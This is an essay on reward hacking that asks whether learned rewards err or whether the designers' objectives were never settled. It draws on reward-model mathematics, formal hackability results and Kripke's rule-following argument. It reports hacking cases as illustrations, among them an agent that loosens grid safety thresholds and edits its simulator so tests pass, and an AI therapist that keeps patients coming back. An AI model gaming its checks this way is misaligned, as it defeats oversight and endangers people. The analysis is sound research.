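# Reward hacking: was the intended objective never settled, or did the reward model get it wrong?

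## Learned rewards and two explanations of reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly on the reward used to train it by doing something its designers did not want. The reward is a number, and training makes behaviour that earns a high number more frequent. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that reward hacking often exposes a mismatch between what the designers specified and what they intended. This assumes that the designers intended something definite. They often did, but people also commission AI systems with aims such as "be helpful" or "be playful", and it is far from obvious that such an aim determines whether each output a system could produce is wanted.

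### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Some rewards already exist, like the score in a video game, and others are easy to program, like a check that a sum is right. But nobody knows how to write a program that scores an explanation for clarity. For qualities like clarity, developers use human or AI judgements to train a second neural network, the reward model, which scores how good each output is.

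The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards the answers that scored well. In this last step the language model is called the "policy", the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions.

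The people or AI models who supply the judgements are called annotators. They seldom give scores. An annotator typically makes a preference comparison, which means picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. The reason, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, is that comparisons are often easier and more reliable than direct scoring.

Getting from picks to numbers takes a model of how people choose, and the standard one dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Suppose that each answer has a strength p, a positive number, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Now write each strength as the exponential of a score r. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

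P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A's chance rises to 73% if it leads by one point, 88% if it leads by two, and 95% if it leads by three.

To train the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that produces a single number. For each comparison, the network scores both answers, and the formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability for the choice the annotator made. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gives the chosen answer 1 and the rejected answer 3, the probability is 12% and the penalty is about 2.1. If the scores are swapped, the penalty falls to about 0.13. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset.

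Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 9 has no meaning by itself.

The policy then trains against these scores. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the objective as expected reward minus β times a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to increase its reward.

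On the textbook reading, the choice formula assumes that a hidden quantity r\* lies behind the comparisons and that annotators report it with some noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this assumption and recommends treating the formula as a local approximation to a messier process. The fitting procedure does not test the assumption. It returns a score for every answer, including answers on which no one, including the annotators, had a settled view.

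### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clear case of reward hacking. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. Later models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors even more often. Staff traced the habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit also spread to answers that did not use the personality, probably partly because developers reused the model's outputs as training examples.

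One explanation is that the reward was wrong. On this view, OpenAI wanted a playful voice without a verbal tic, that wish was definite enough to cover goblins, and the reward overrated them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) formalises this idea. It assumes a true reward function that represents the underlying objective, and hacking occurs where the proxy (the reward actually used) scores some behaviour far above its true value.

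The second possible explanation is that nothing anyone at OpenAI had thought, said or done before the goblin metaphors multiplied determined how many creature metaphors a playful personality should use. On this view, when people saw what training had produced and disliked it, they were making a new decision rather than discovering what they had wanted all along. This resembles Saul Kripke's argument that a finite record of past use does not determine which rule a person was following. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies that argument to language models.

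The goblin case gives some support to each explanation. The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for "playful use of language", and OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming, so it seems not to have decided beforehand how much of this was acceptable. But the creatures also appeared in responses to users who had never chosen the personality, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI had no view about that.

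Writers on the subject easily slide between the two explanations. Singha posits a true reward function, then treats disagreement among annotators as a sign of "ambiguity in the underlying objective". The two statements are consistent if this means that the objective is hard to discern. But if it means that the objective itself is ambiguous where annotators disagree, there is no true value there for the proxy to exceed, and the definition of hacking does not apply.

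### No fact, or a fact out of sight

An unsettled objective is easy to confuse with a definite one that the training data fail to identify. Suppose every comparison in a dataset sets a long, accurate answer against a short, inaccurate one, and the annotators always pick the accurate one. A reward model that tracks accuracy and one that tracks length both fit these data perfectly. The objective is still definite, because the people who commissioned the training want accuracy and would say so at once if asked.

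This is underdetermination. There may be a fact about what the objective requires, but the available evidence fits several answers. Indeterminacy is the stronger condition that no such fact exists in the case at hand, so no evidence could reveal one.

In *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, A. W. Moore considers pairs of incompatible accounts that fit all possible evidence equally well. The choice between them is underdetermined if some fact makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does. Underdetermination in machine learning is usually weaker than Moore's, because it means only that the evidence collected so far is not enough to settle the choice. A few hundred better-chosen comparisons, or one question to the right person, might be enough.

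This distinction is easy to miss. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that rival translations of a language can fit everything about how its speakers behave, and that no further fact then makes one of them correct. Noam Chomsky objected that every science is in this position, because its evidence always fits more than one theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* quotes Quine's reply that Chomsky had missed the distinction rather than dismissed it. Scientists with two theories that fit the evidence still suppose that there is a fact about how the world is, whereas Quine claimed that there is no such fact for a translator to discover when two translations fit equally well.

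The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives simpler examples. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese may get an answer by calculating his body mass index, but someone who asks whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him has no measurement to make. The article also warns against being too quick to decide that a question has no answer. One can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable. So failing to find out what an objective requires is weak evidence that it requires nothing in particular.

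### Admissible reward functions

An objective can be definite about some outputs and leave others unsettled. Theories of vagueness offer an exact way to express this. *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (Varzi, 2007) examines an approach on which a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise has no truth value.

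Put reward functions in the place of precise meanings. A reward function is admissible if it is compatible with everything that fixes the intended objective, that is, with everything that fixes what the people who commissioned the training wanted the system to achieve. Two definitions follow:

- A **clear error** is a ranking by the reward model that every admissible reward function reverses.
- An **unsettled case** is a pair of outputs that some admissible reward functions rank one way and others the other way.

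Indeterminacy now means that the admissible functions disagree about a pair. In cases of underdetermination, they may all agree, but nobody can tell from the data what they agree on.

One can use the device to sort cases without believing that it gives the right account of vague language. However, it does not settle which reward functions are admissible. Varzi calls the question of what makes a precise meaning admissible notoriously difficult, and it is no easier for reward functions. Two people who disagree about what determines an objective (the written instructions, say, or what the designers would decide on reflection) will admit different functions, and then disagree about which verdicts are errors.

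### Three answers about vaccines

Suppose a company wants an assistant that explains things well to ordinary readers, and a user asks how vaccines work. Answer A is short and clear, B is long and clear, and C is long and padded. Three reward functions are consistent with everything that determines what the company wants. The first rewards brevity, the second rewards fullness, and the third slightly favours brevity. The company has also trained a reward model.

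| | A: short, clear | B: long, clear | C: long, padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible function 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Admissible function 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Admissible function 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Reward model | 6 | 8 | 9 |

All three admissible functions score A above C, by 8 to 1, 5 to 2 and 7 to 2, but the reward model scores C above A, by 9 to 6. This is a clear error, however long one thinks a good explanation should be. Its ranking of C above B is also a clear error.

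The pair A and B, however, is unsettled, because the first and third functions rank A higher and the second ranks B higher. By scoring B two points higher, the reward model settles a question that the company's objective left open. The number of admissible functions that rank A higher carries no weight, because each function is only one way of completing an incomplete objective. A reward model that scored A above B would also have settled the question. A tie would not be neutral either, because none of the three functions rates A and B as equally good.

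The unsettled case and the clear errors cannot be told apart by the reward model's scores. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores imply a 95% chance that an annotator prefers C to A, an 88% chance for B over A, and a 73% chance for C over B, so the unsettled case, B over A, falls between the two errors. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in real reward models. In two datasets where several annotators had judged each pair, standard reward models favoured one answer about as firmly when the annotators were split as when they agreed. Length was a common cause of the splits, figuring in 38% of the disagreements analysed in one dataset and 44% in the other. A split among annotators does not prove that a case is unsettled, since the company may have decided it without telling them, but it does show that a pair like A and B is not unusual.

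Suppose the company now collects comparisons that penalise padding and retrains the reward model. The score of C drops from 9 to 2, and both clear errors disappear. The policy had been moving towards padded answers, but now it moves towards long, clear ones like B, because the reward model still scores B above A. Some users will complain about the length, and someone at the company may well report that some reward hacking remains. But the reward model's treatment of B is not wrong under any admissible ranking, and the company still has to make a decision about length.

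The diagnosis would change if the company had already decided that the shorter of two clear answers is better, and had recorded this in a design document that no annotator ever saw. The second function would then be inadmissible. Both remaining functions rank A above B, so the reward model would clearly be wrong to score B higher, even though its scores and every comparison in its training data would be unchanged. This is underdetermination, and someone with only the data could not distinguish it from the unsettled case.

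So a complaint like "the reward model has learned to like long answers" can cover two different faults. In the original example, the step from A to B decides something the objective left open, while the step from B to C is a mistake by any admissible standard. A reward model could produce both simply by learning to score longer answers higher. Whether the reward model was wrong or the objective was unsettled therefore has no single answer for the model as a whole, and one has to ask about particular pairs of outputs.

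## The view that the objective was fixed and the model got it wrong

Most technical work on reward hacking assumes that the objective was fixed and, like Singha's paper, measures a proxy against a true reward function. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) suggest that the reward in use is often only a proxy for what designers want, because it is impractical to write a reward that perfectly captures a complex real-world task. Their title refers to the old observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Given a true reward and a proxy, one can define hacking exactly and prove when it is possible.

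### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Write J for the total reward a policy can expect. The proxy is hackable if the policies under consideration include two, π and π′, such that

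J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms. If the proxy gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (1 against 0) but less true reward (1 against 2), so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is also incomplete, but it is unhackable because no swap of one set of rooms for another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

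This safety depends on the robot having only eight fixed plans to choose from. Suppose it can also act at random, and that it currently cleans the kitchen every day and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Its expected proxy reward is 0.5 and its expected true reward is 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, the proxy reward rises to 1 while the true reward falls to 1, so the same proxy is now hackable.

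Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment their framework covers. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose their actions with some probability, a proxy that is not constant is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does (leaving aside a true reward that is itself constant). A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, some small change to the policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. This remains true among policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward, because there is still room among them for small changes.

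The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward into a function that reverses one of its rankings. Before the first ranking reverses, the two policies it compares must tie, and a proxy that turns a strict ranking into a tie without reversing any other is unhackable. For example, the proxy that ignores the kitchen scores a clean kitchen and a dirty one the same, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one among the eight plans.

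Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It takes into account policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training is unlikely to find if they are complex. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not also solve climate change. A proxy can also be hackable without leading to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy, as when a driving policy does worse than typical human drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict definition and uses a version of it in its proofs. Both this definition and Skalse and colleagues' need a true reward to compare against.

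### How a means becomes an end

These theorems show that training could exploit almost any discrepancy between proxy and true reward, but not where the discrepancies come from. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) trace some of them to people's choices, which reflect what people want as a means to something else as well as what they want for its own sake.

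Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case a good assistant cooks more vegetables, and in the second it looks for a healthier ice cream. In some activities it is easy to separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), explains that in chess one can give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, because a player cares about keeping the queen only as far as it helps to win. In most areas nobody can write down such rewards, so developers turn to comparisons.

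For tasks that unfold over time, annotators usually compare two short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that they add up the reward within each clip and tend to choose the clip with the higher total. But people also care about where a clip ends. A clip that ends just short of the goal looks better than one that ends far away, even if neither contains any reward. Marklund and colleagues model annotators as adding to each clip's total the value of its final situation, meaning the reward they expect to follow from it. The standard method has no separate term for this value, so it counts it as reward. They prove that the learned reward equals the value function, up to a constant, in the simplest case, where each comparison is between two single moves from the same starting point, the comparisons link all the situations, and the data are unlimited.

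Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show what follows with an environment of three states. The agent waits in the first, which gives no reward. The second is a means to the goal, and the agent loses one point there. The third is the goal, which earns a large reward and returns the agent to waiting. If the goal is worth 100 points and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1 in 98 chance of success, an agent that always tries to move on spends, on average, 98 of every 100 steps waiting, one at the means and one at the goal. (The extended version of their paper derives the general formula.) The agent earns an average of 0.99 points per step, the most that any policy can.

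Now suppose a developer learns the reward from comparisons. If the waiting state is set to zero, the means is worth 97.02, because an agent already there has avoided an average wait of 98 steps at 0.99 points each. The goal is one step further and is worth 99.01.

| | Waiting | Means | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 97.02 | 99.01 |
| Steps in 100 if the agent always moves on | 98 | 1 | 1 |
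| Steps in 100 if the agent stays at the means | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The learned reward gives 1.96 points a step for moving on and 97.02 for staying at the means. Training therefore favours staying, even though its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible result in this environment. Partial confusion can have the same effect. With these numbers, blending just over 2% of the value function into the true reward is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, will do if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

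The danger arises when the goal is hard to revisit and some valuable step towards it is easy to repeat. One Atari agent, for example, stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to fetch a key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for progressively longer. A reward learned from comparisons of therapy transcripts would probably score the one-minute successes highly. A cured patient stops coming and yields no more reward, so the AI therapist would earn the most reward by never asking for more than a minute.

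Their theorem covers only the three-situation example, and they do not expect real learned rewards to be exact blends of this kind. But the therapist is a good case for the view that the objective was fixed. The aim was recovery, and no admissible reward function ranks endless one-minute exercises above it. The error was in the formula that turned choices into scores. Van Roy describes a choice formula with a separate term for value, which lets developers learn both reward and value, so it may be possible to recover the right answer from the comparisons even when the standard method gets it wrong.

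### Why designers do not just write the objective down

If designers know what they want, one might ask why they so often fail to say it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same three authors answer that there is too much to say. They imagine a designer with a true reward for every outcome and a highly capable agent that maximises a proxy. The proxy carries only a limited number of bits of information about the true reward. To keep the expected true reward above a safety threshold, they prove, the proxy must carry at least

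K / p

bits, where K grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome. Identifying one safe outcome is not enough, because it may turn out to be unreachable. The designer needs a list of roughly 1/p alternatives. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

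One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It earns reward for having few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The utility company can patch the reward once it has seen this, but it could not have listed every such trick beforehand. It was against editing the simulator even without a written rule forbidding it.

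The proof supports the view less than this example does, because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one outcome's reward gives no information about another's. No designer has considered billions of outcomes one at a time. If a designer's wishes cover them all, it is because general wishes, such as keeping the power on safely, extend to cases nobody has thought about. The rewards are then not independent, and the bound does not apply as stated. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, but the groups are still independent of one another. The bound is therefore most secure for objectives that probably no human has, and it is hard to see what could have settled preferences with so little pattern.

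### A true reward by assumption

The formal results assume that a true reward exists, so they are not evidence that one does. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability is symmetric, so the same pairs of reward functions are hackable if the labels "proxy" and "true" are swapped. Their theorems describe how any two reward functions are related, whether or not anyone wants what either function rewards.

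The main theorem also applies if the objective is partly unsettled. Suppose that two admissible reward functions, neither of them constant, rank some policies differently. Over all stochastic policies, a non-constant proxy is unhackable with respect to either function only if it ranks every policy as that function does. Since the two rankings differ, no non-constant proxy is unhackable with respect to both. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a single true reward to several admissible ones.

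Experiments have a similar limitation. Researchers usually study reward hacking in games and simulators where they have chosen the true reward, and experiments on over-optimisation often use a second reward model as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxies by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five. Such experiments show that hacking can occur when the objective is definite and the reward is faulty. But the experimenters fixed the objective in advance, and an instruction like "be playful" may not be definite in that way.

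### Recognising a hack

For open-ended aims, the case for a fixed objective relies on less formal arguments. The most natural one is that people recognise most hacks at once. No one who watches a racing boat circle to collect power-ups without ever finishing the race wonders whether this was intended. If nothing had settled the objective beforehand, we would expect people to hesitate. Their immediate verdict suggests that they are applying a standard they already had.

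But people can also react immediately to something they had no view on. Someone may hate a new ringtone within a second of hearing it, although nothing they had ever thought or said determined whether they wanted it. A developer who winces at a goblin metaphor may likewise be forming a new standard while feeling that they already held it. The examples are also a biased sample, because people call a behaviour a hack when it strikes somebody as wrong, and seldom when it leaves everyone unsure. This partly explains why most known hacks are easy to recognise.

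Agreement between people is better evidence of a fixed objective than the speed of their judgments. If ten people watched the boat without hearing one another's opinions, and each invented a standard on the spot, they could judge it by its points, its steering or its lap times. It would be odd for all ten to choose the same one. A standard they already shared would explain their agreement much more simply. If this argument is right, agreement should also weaken where the objective is unsettled, and Zhang and colleagues found that annotators do often disagree over matters such as length.

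One can reply that people with similar brains and upbringings will invent similar standards, so all ten might hate the ringtone too. But then they were already disposed to hate it before they heard it. Whether the ringtone was unwanted all along depends on whether such a disposition helps fix an objective, or whether only actual thoughts, statements and decisions do. The boat's objective was settled either way, because its designers had a race in mind before training began.

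It also matters who agrees. If ten strangers independently prefer the longer of two vaccine explanations, that is some evidence of common taste, but the company that commissioned the assistant may have decided on short ones. Evidence about the company's objective would require separately asking the people who set it, preferably before they had seen what training produced.

### Whether alignment presupposes a fact

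A second informal argument is that if nothing fixes what we want, then nothing fixes whether an AI system is aligned with it, so there is no alignment problem. Since there clearly is one, something must fix what we want.

Someone who doubts that there is such a fact could accept the first step and conclude that talk of alignment is confused. That conclusion is hard to believe mainly because some behaviour, like the grid agent's, is obviously not what anyone wanted. So this argument depends on the same clear cases as the argument from recognition, and adds little to them.

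It also doesn't show that every output has a true reward. A host may have no settled view on whether it is rude to arrive twenty minutes late for dinner, but a guest who arrives the next day is certainly late. If a system's behaviour is bad under every admissible reward function, the system is misaligned, however much those functions disagree about other things. In the vaccine example, a policy that pads its answers goes against the company's aim, whatever the company later decides about length. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last in a series of essays on value learning (getting an AI system to learn what people want), goes further and urges researchers to work out how to do this without assuming "True Values" at all. One can evidently reject a single true objective and still think there is a problem to solve.

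A defender of the fixed objective can accept most of this. The defender can still say that the reward model was wrong about padding as long as the company's aim settled that comparison, even if it didn't settle every other one. But the defender has to give up the single true reward function that the formal literature uses to measure hacking. Suppose the base policy gives the short, clear answer A, and training moves the assistant to the long, clear answer B. This change loses three points under the first admissible function, gains three under the second and loses one under the third. By the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, the assistant is reward hacking if the first or third function is the true reward, and has improved if the second is. The company's objective doesn't determine which function to use.

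## The view that the objective was never fully fixed

The vaccine company had not settled how long a good explanation should be. The local version of the view holds that most objectives have gaps like this one, and that intentions settle ordinary cases but not strange ones. The global version holds that nothing ever settles what a person meant. Few people believe the global version, but the argument for it is unusually exact, and it is surprisingly hard to say where it goes wrong.

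### Plus and quus

The argument comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which develops remarks by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out its main example. Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

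x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 but disputes which function Jones meant. All her past sums involved numbers below 57, where plus and quus agree, so her past answers fit both. She also never told herself that 68 + 57 should come to 125. In *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Sider quotes Kripke's admission that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function.

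Jones will probably reply that she learned a rule, not a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has also used the word "count" only a finite number of times. Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that joining two heaps gives 5 if either heap had 57 or more marbles. If she explains "count" with a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too. She has to stop somewhere, and the sceptic can raise the same doubt about the rule she stops at.

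She might also say that plus is simpler, since quus needs a special clause. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a university handout, explains Kripke's answer with the example of electrons. Physicists cannot observe electrons directly, so they choose a theory that gives simple explanations of what they can observe. A higher being who could see electrons would not need to rely on simplicity. Simplicity can help people guess a fact they have limited access to, but it can't create one, and the sceptic claims that there is no fact about whether plus or quus was meant.

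So the sceptic's claim is about what the facts are (indeterminacy), not what Jones can know (underdetermination). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants Jones perfect powers of thought and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that could determine what she meant. If she still can't find one that singles out plus, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. The fact would also have to make 125 the answer she ought to give, not just the answer she will give. Kripke considers about ten candidates, including mental images and dispositions to answer in certain ways, and rejects them all.

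### Two rewards that fit the same comparisons

Almost the same argument applies to reward models. Suppose the company's annotators have compared thousands of answers, all shorter than 2,000 words. Suppose also that a reward function r, which scores clarity, fits every comparison. Define a second function, r′, that equals r for answers shorter than 2,000 words and −r for all others.

| | r | r′ |
|---|---|---|
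| Clear answer, 300 words | 3 | 3 |
| Muddled answer, 300 words | 1 | 1 |
| Clear answer, 3,000 words | 3 | −3 |
| Muddled answer, 3,000 words | 1 | −1 |

The two functions give every comparison in the dataset the same probability under the Bradley-Terry formula, so they fit the data equally well. But they make opposite predictions about the long answers: r gives an annotator an 88% chance of preferring the clear one, and r′ gives a 12% chance. The company could rule out r′ by collecting comparisons of longer answers, but any finite dataset leaves some function that fits equally well and departs from r elsewhere, perhaps at 5,000 words or on a topic that nobody has asked about yet.

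So far this is only underdetermination, since the company surely wants clear answers at any length. The sceptic asks what makes that true. The designers may have written "be clear", but they have applied that word to a finite number of answers, so perhaps they meant a quality that matches clarity in answers under 2,000 words and muddle in longer ones. If they write a longer specification, the sceptic will ask the same question about its words. On this argument, nothing they have thought, said or done makes r, rather than r′, the reward function they intended.

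An engineer may object that no real network would learn r′. Training has inductive biases, meaning tendencies to generalise in some ways rather than others, and these usually favour functions like r. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* considers a similar reply for language models and argues that adding a bias towards the right rule does not give a model a general ability to follow rules. The reply faces a further difficulty with reward models, because a bias in the network explains which function the network learns but not which function the company meant. With a different bias, the network might have learned r′ while the company's intentions stayed the same. The engineer's objection repeats Jones's appeal to simplicity, but places the preference for simple functions in the network.

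### If nothing was ever meant

The global version of this view is too strong because it implies that reward hacking never occurs. If nothing makes r rather than r′ the intended reward, then every reward function is admissible. Any ranking then agrees with some admissible function, so no ranking is clearly an error. It would also follow that the power company's designers were not against the agent editing the simulator, or against anything else it might do.

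Kripke's doubt also doesn't help explain reward hacking. To explain why a reward went wrong over goblins, we need a difference between creature metaphors and the many matters on which nothing went wrong, and Kripke's doubt applies to all of them equally. If OpenAI's objective was unsettled about goblins only because no finite record determines a rule, it was just as unsettled about whether ChatGPT should answer in the user's language.

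The argument also seems to refute itself, since if nobody means anything by any word, the sceptic's own words mean nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker made a similar reply. They held that a genuine sceptic doubts whether we can know what someone means but does not deny that they mean something, and they called Kripke's argument "conceptual nihilism". Kripke called the conclusion "insane and intolerable". But seeing that the conclusion must be false does not show which step in the argument is wrong.

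Kripke's response to the sceptic relies on a distinction that the philosopher George Wilson later drew between two conclusions. The basic conclusion is that no fact of the sort the sceptic demands makes it true that Jones means plus, and the radical conclusion is that Jones means nothing. The radical conclusion follows from the basic one only if meaning something has to consist in such a fact. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion but denies that meaning requires such a fact.

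### Error as what other people would correct

This is the "sceptical solution". It replaces the question of what makes "Jones means plus" true with the question of when people may properly say it. They may say it when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases and her mistakes are not bizarre, as answering 5 would be. Saying such things is useful because people depend on one another to go on in the same way. A customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples" needs the grocer to use all three words as other people do. Kripke treats people's agreement as a brute fact about human life and offers no deeper explanation of it.

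On this account, Jones makes a mistake when she gives an answer that others in her community would not accept. A man alone on an island since birth could not make a mistake, because there would be no difference between what was right and what seemed right to him.

On this view, reward models can still make errors. A ranking is an error if the people whose shared practice the system has to fit would generally reject it. They would reject r′ when it put a muddled answer above a clear one, and they could properly call that an error even if no fact about the designers' minds had ever singled out r. If the same people split over whether a short or a long explanation of vaccines is better, their practice doesn't settle which ranking is right. The sceptical solution therefore restores something very like the distinction between clear errors and unsettled cases. Anyone who starts with the global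 version and repairs it so that some outputs can be hacks ends up close to the local version.

Appealing to a community may not solve the problem. The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a community is in the same position as the man on the island, because whatever seems right to all its members is right. If everyone who judged a chatbot came to like flattery, flattery would no longer count as an error. A community has also done only finitely many sums, so its record fits quus-like functions just as Jones's does.

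The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a more basic objection. The sceptical solution needs rules about when people may say that Jones means plus, and the sceptic can reinterpret those rules as well. The rule "Say it if her answers agree with ours" might mean agreement until the end of next year and disagreement afterwards. If no fact excludes that reading, the sceptical solution has no definite content. If some fact does exclude it, there are facts about meaning, and the sceptic was wrong to deny them.

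Wilson reads the sceptical solution differently. In his view there are facts about meaning, but what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". Critics reply that the sceptic's challenge defeats this proposal too. However, one can accept a weaker, local version, that some of what we mean (perhaps how many goblins are too many) gets settled only over time, without relying on Kripke or taking a position on quus.

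### Where intentions run out

An example from Wittgenstein fits the local version better than quus does. In his lectures on the foundations of mathematics, he imagined training someone to apply a formula to numbers below 100, and said that perhaps he would not mind what they did at 100. The teacher he imagined has definite wishes only for numbers below 100, so no answer the pupil gives at 100 would be wrong. Jones, by contrast, cares very much whether the answer to 68 + 57 is 125.

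His remarks also suggest an account of alignment. An instruction never contains everything needed to apply it, but people apply most instructions alike because they have similar minds and training and correct one another. A machine has been trained differently, so it may apply the same instruction in a way that no person would. On this account, there is usually a fact about what an instruction requires, but it depends on people's shared way of using instructions rather than on the words. If people have no shared way of dealing with some case, there may be no fact about what the instruction requires in that case.

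An objective has a gap where people's general wishes, applied to the case at hand, support different answers or none. This can happen in familiar cases. People have been explaining things to one another for a very long time without settling how long an explanation should be. A new case, on the other hand, may already have a settled answer. Jones had never met 68 + 57, but unless the sceptic is right, the answer was already settled. The people at the power company had never thought about edits to the simulator, but they were still against them. Strange cases probably have more of these gaps, but the local version of the view does not require a case to be strange.

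### Journalists in the Cold War

The best-known argument that human values have gaps is Stuart Armstrong's *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. It starts with a 1950 survey of Americans. When pollsters first asked whether communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be able to do the same in the Soviet Union. When pollsters reversed the order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones.

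Armstrong accepts that some of these people had firm views about press freedom or national security, but he thinks most had a mild attachment to both, and the first question brought one to mind more strongly than the other. He rejects the question of what their "real" values were, comparing it to asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup. Everyone knows that Diego Maradona scored a goal with his hand and that Argentina took the trophy, so presumably there is nothing left to find out. Armstrong calls such values "underdetermined", but by the definitions used here he means indeterminate, because he doesn't think there was an answer for pollsters to uncover.

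If the two groups of respondents were alike, at least 37% of people would have said yes to the communist journalists in one order and no in the other, because the totals differ by that much. The remaining 63% may all have had stable views. The unstable answers seem to follow a principle that the two countries should treat each other's journalists alike. Someone who has just refused the communists feels bound to refuse the Americans, and someone who has just admitted the Americans feels bound to admit the communists. Many respondents may have been definite about equal treatment, but that is compatible with admitting both groups or refusing both, and their choice between these apparently depended on the order of the questions.

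The percentages alone do not prove that nothing settled the choice. Fear of communism may have led people who believed in a free press to give an answer that misrepresented them, in which case one order measured their values better than the other. Armstrong's reading requires that neither order be more correct. That is plausible for people who had hardly thought about the matter, and he remarks that people are most changeable on the issues they have thought about least.

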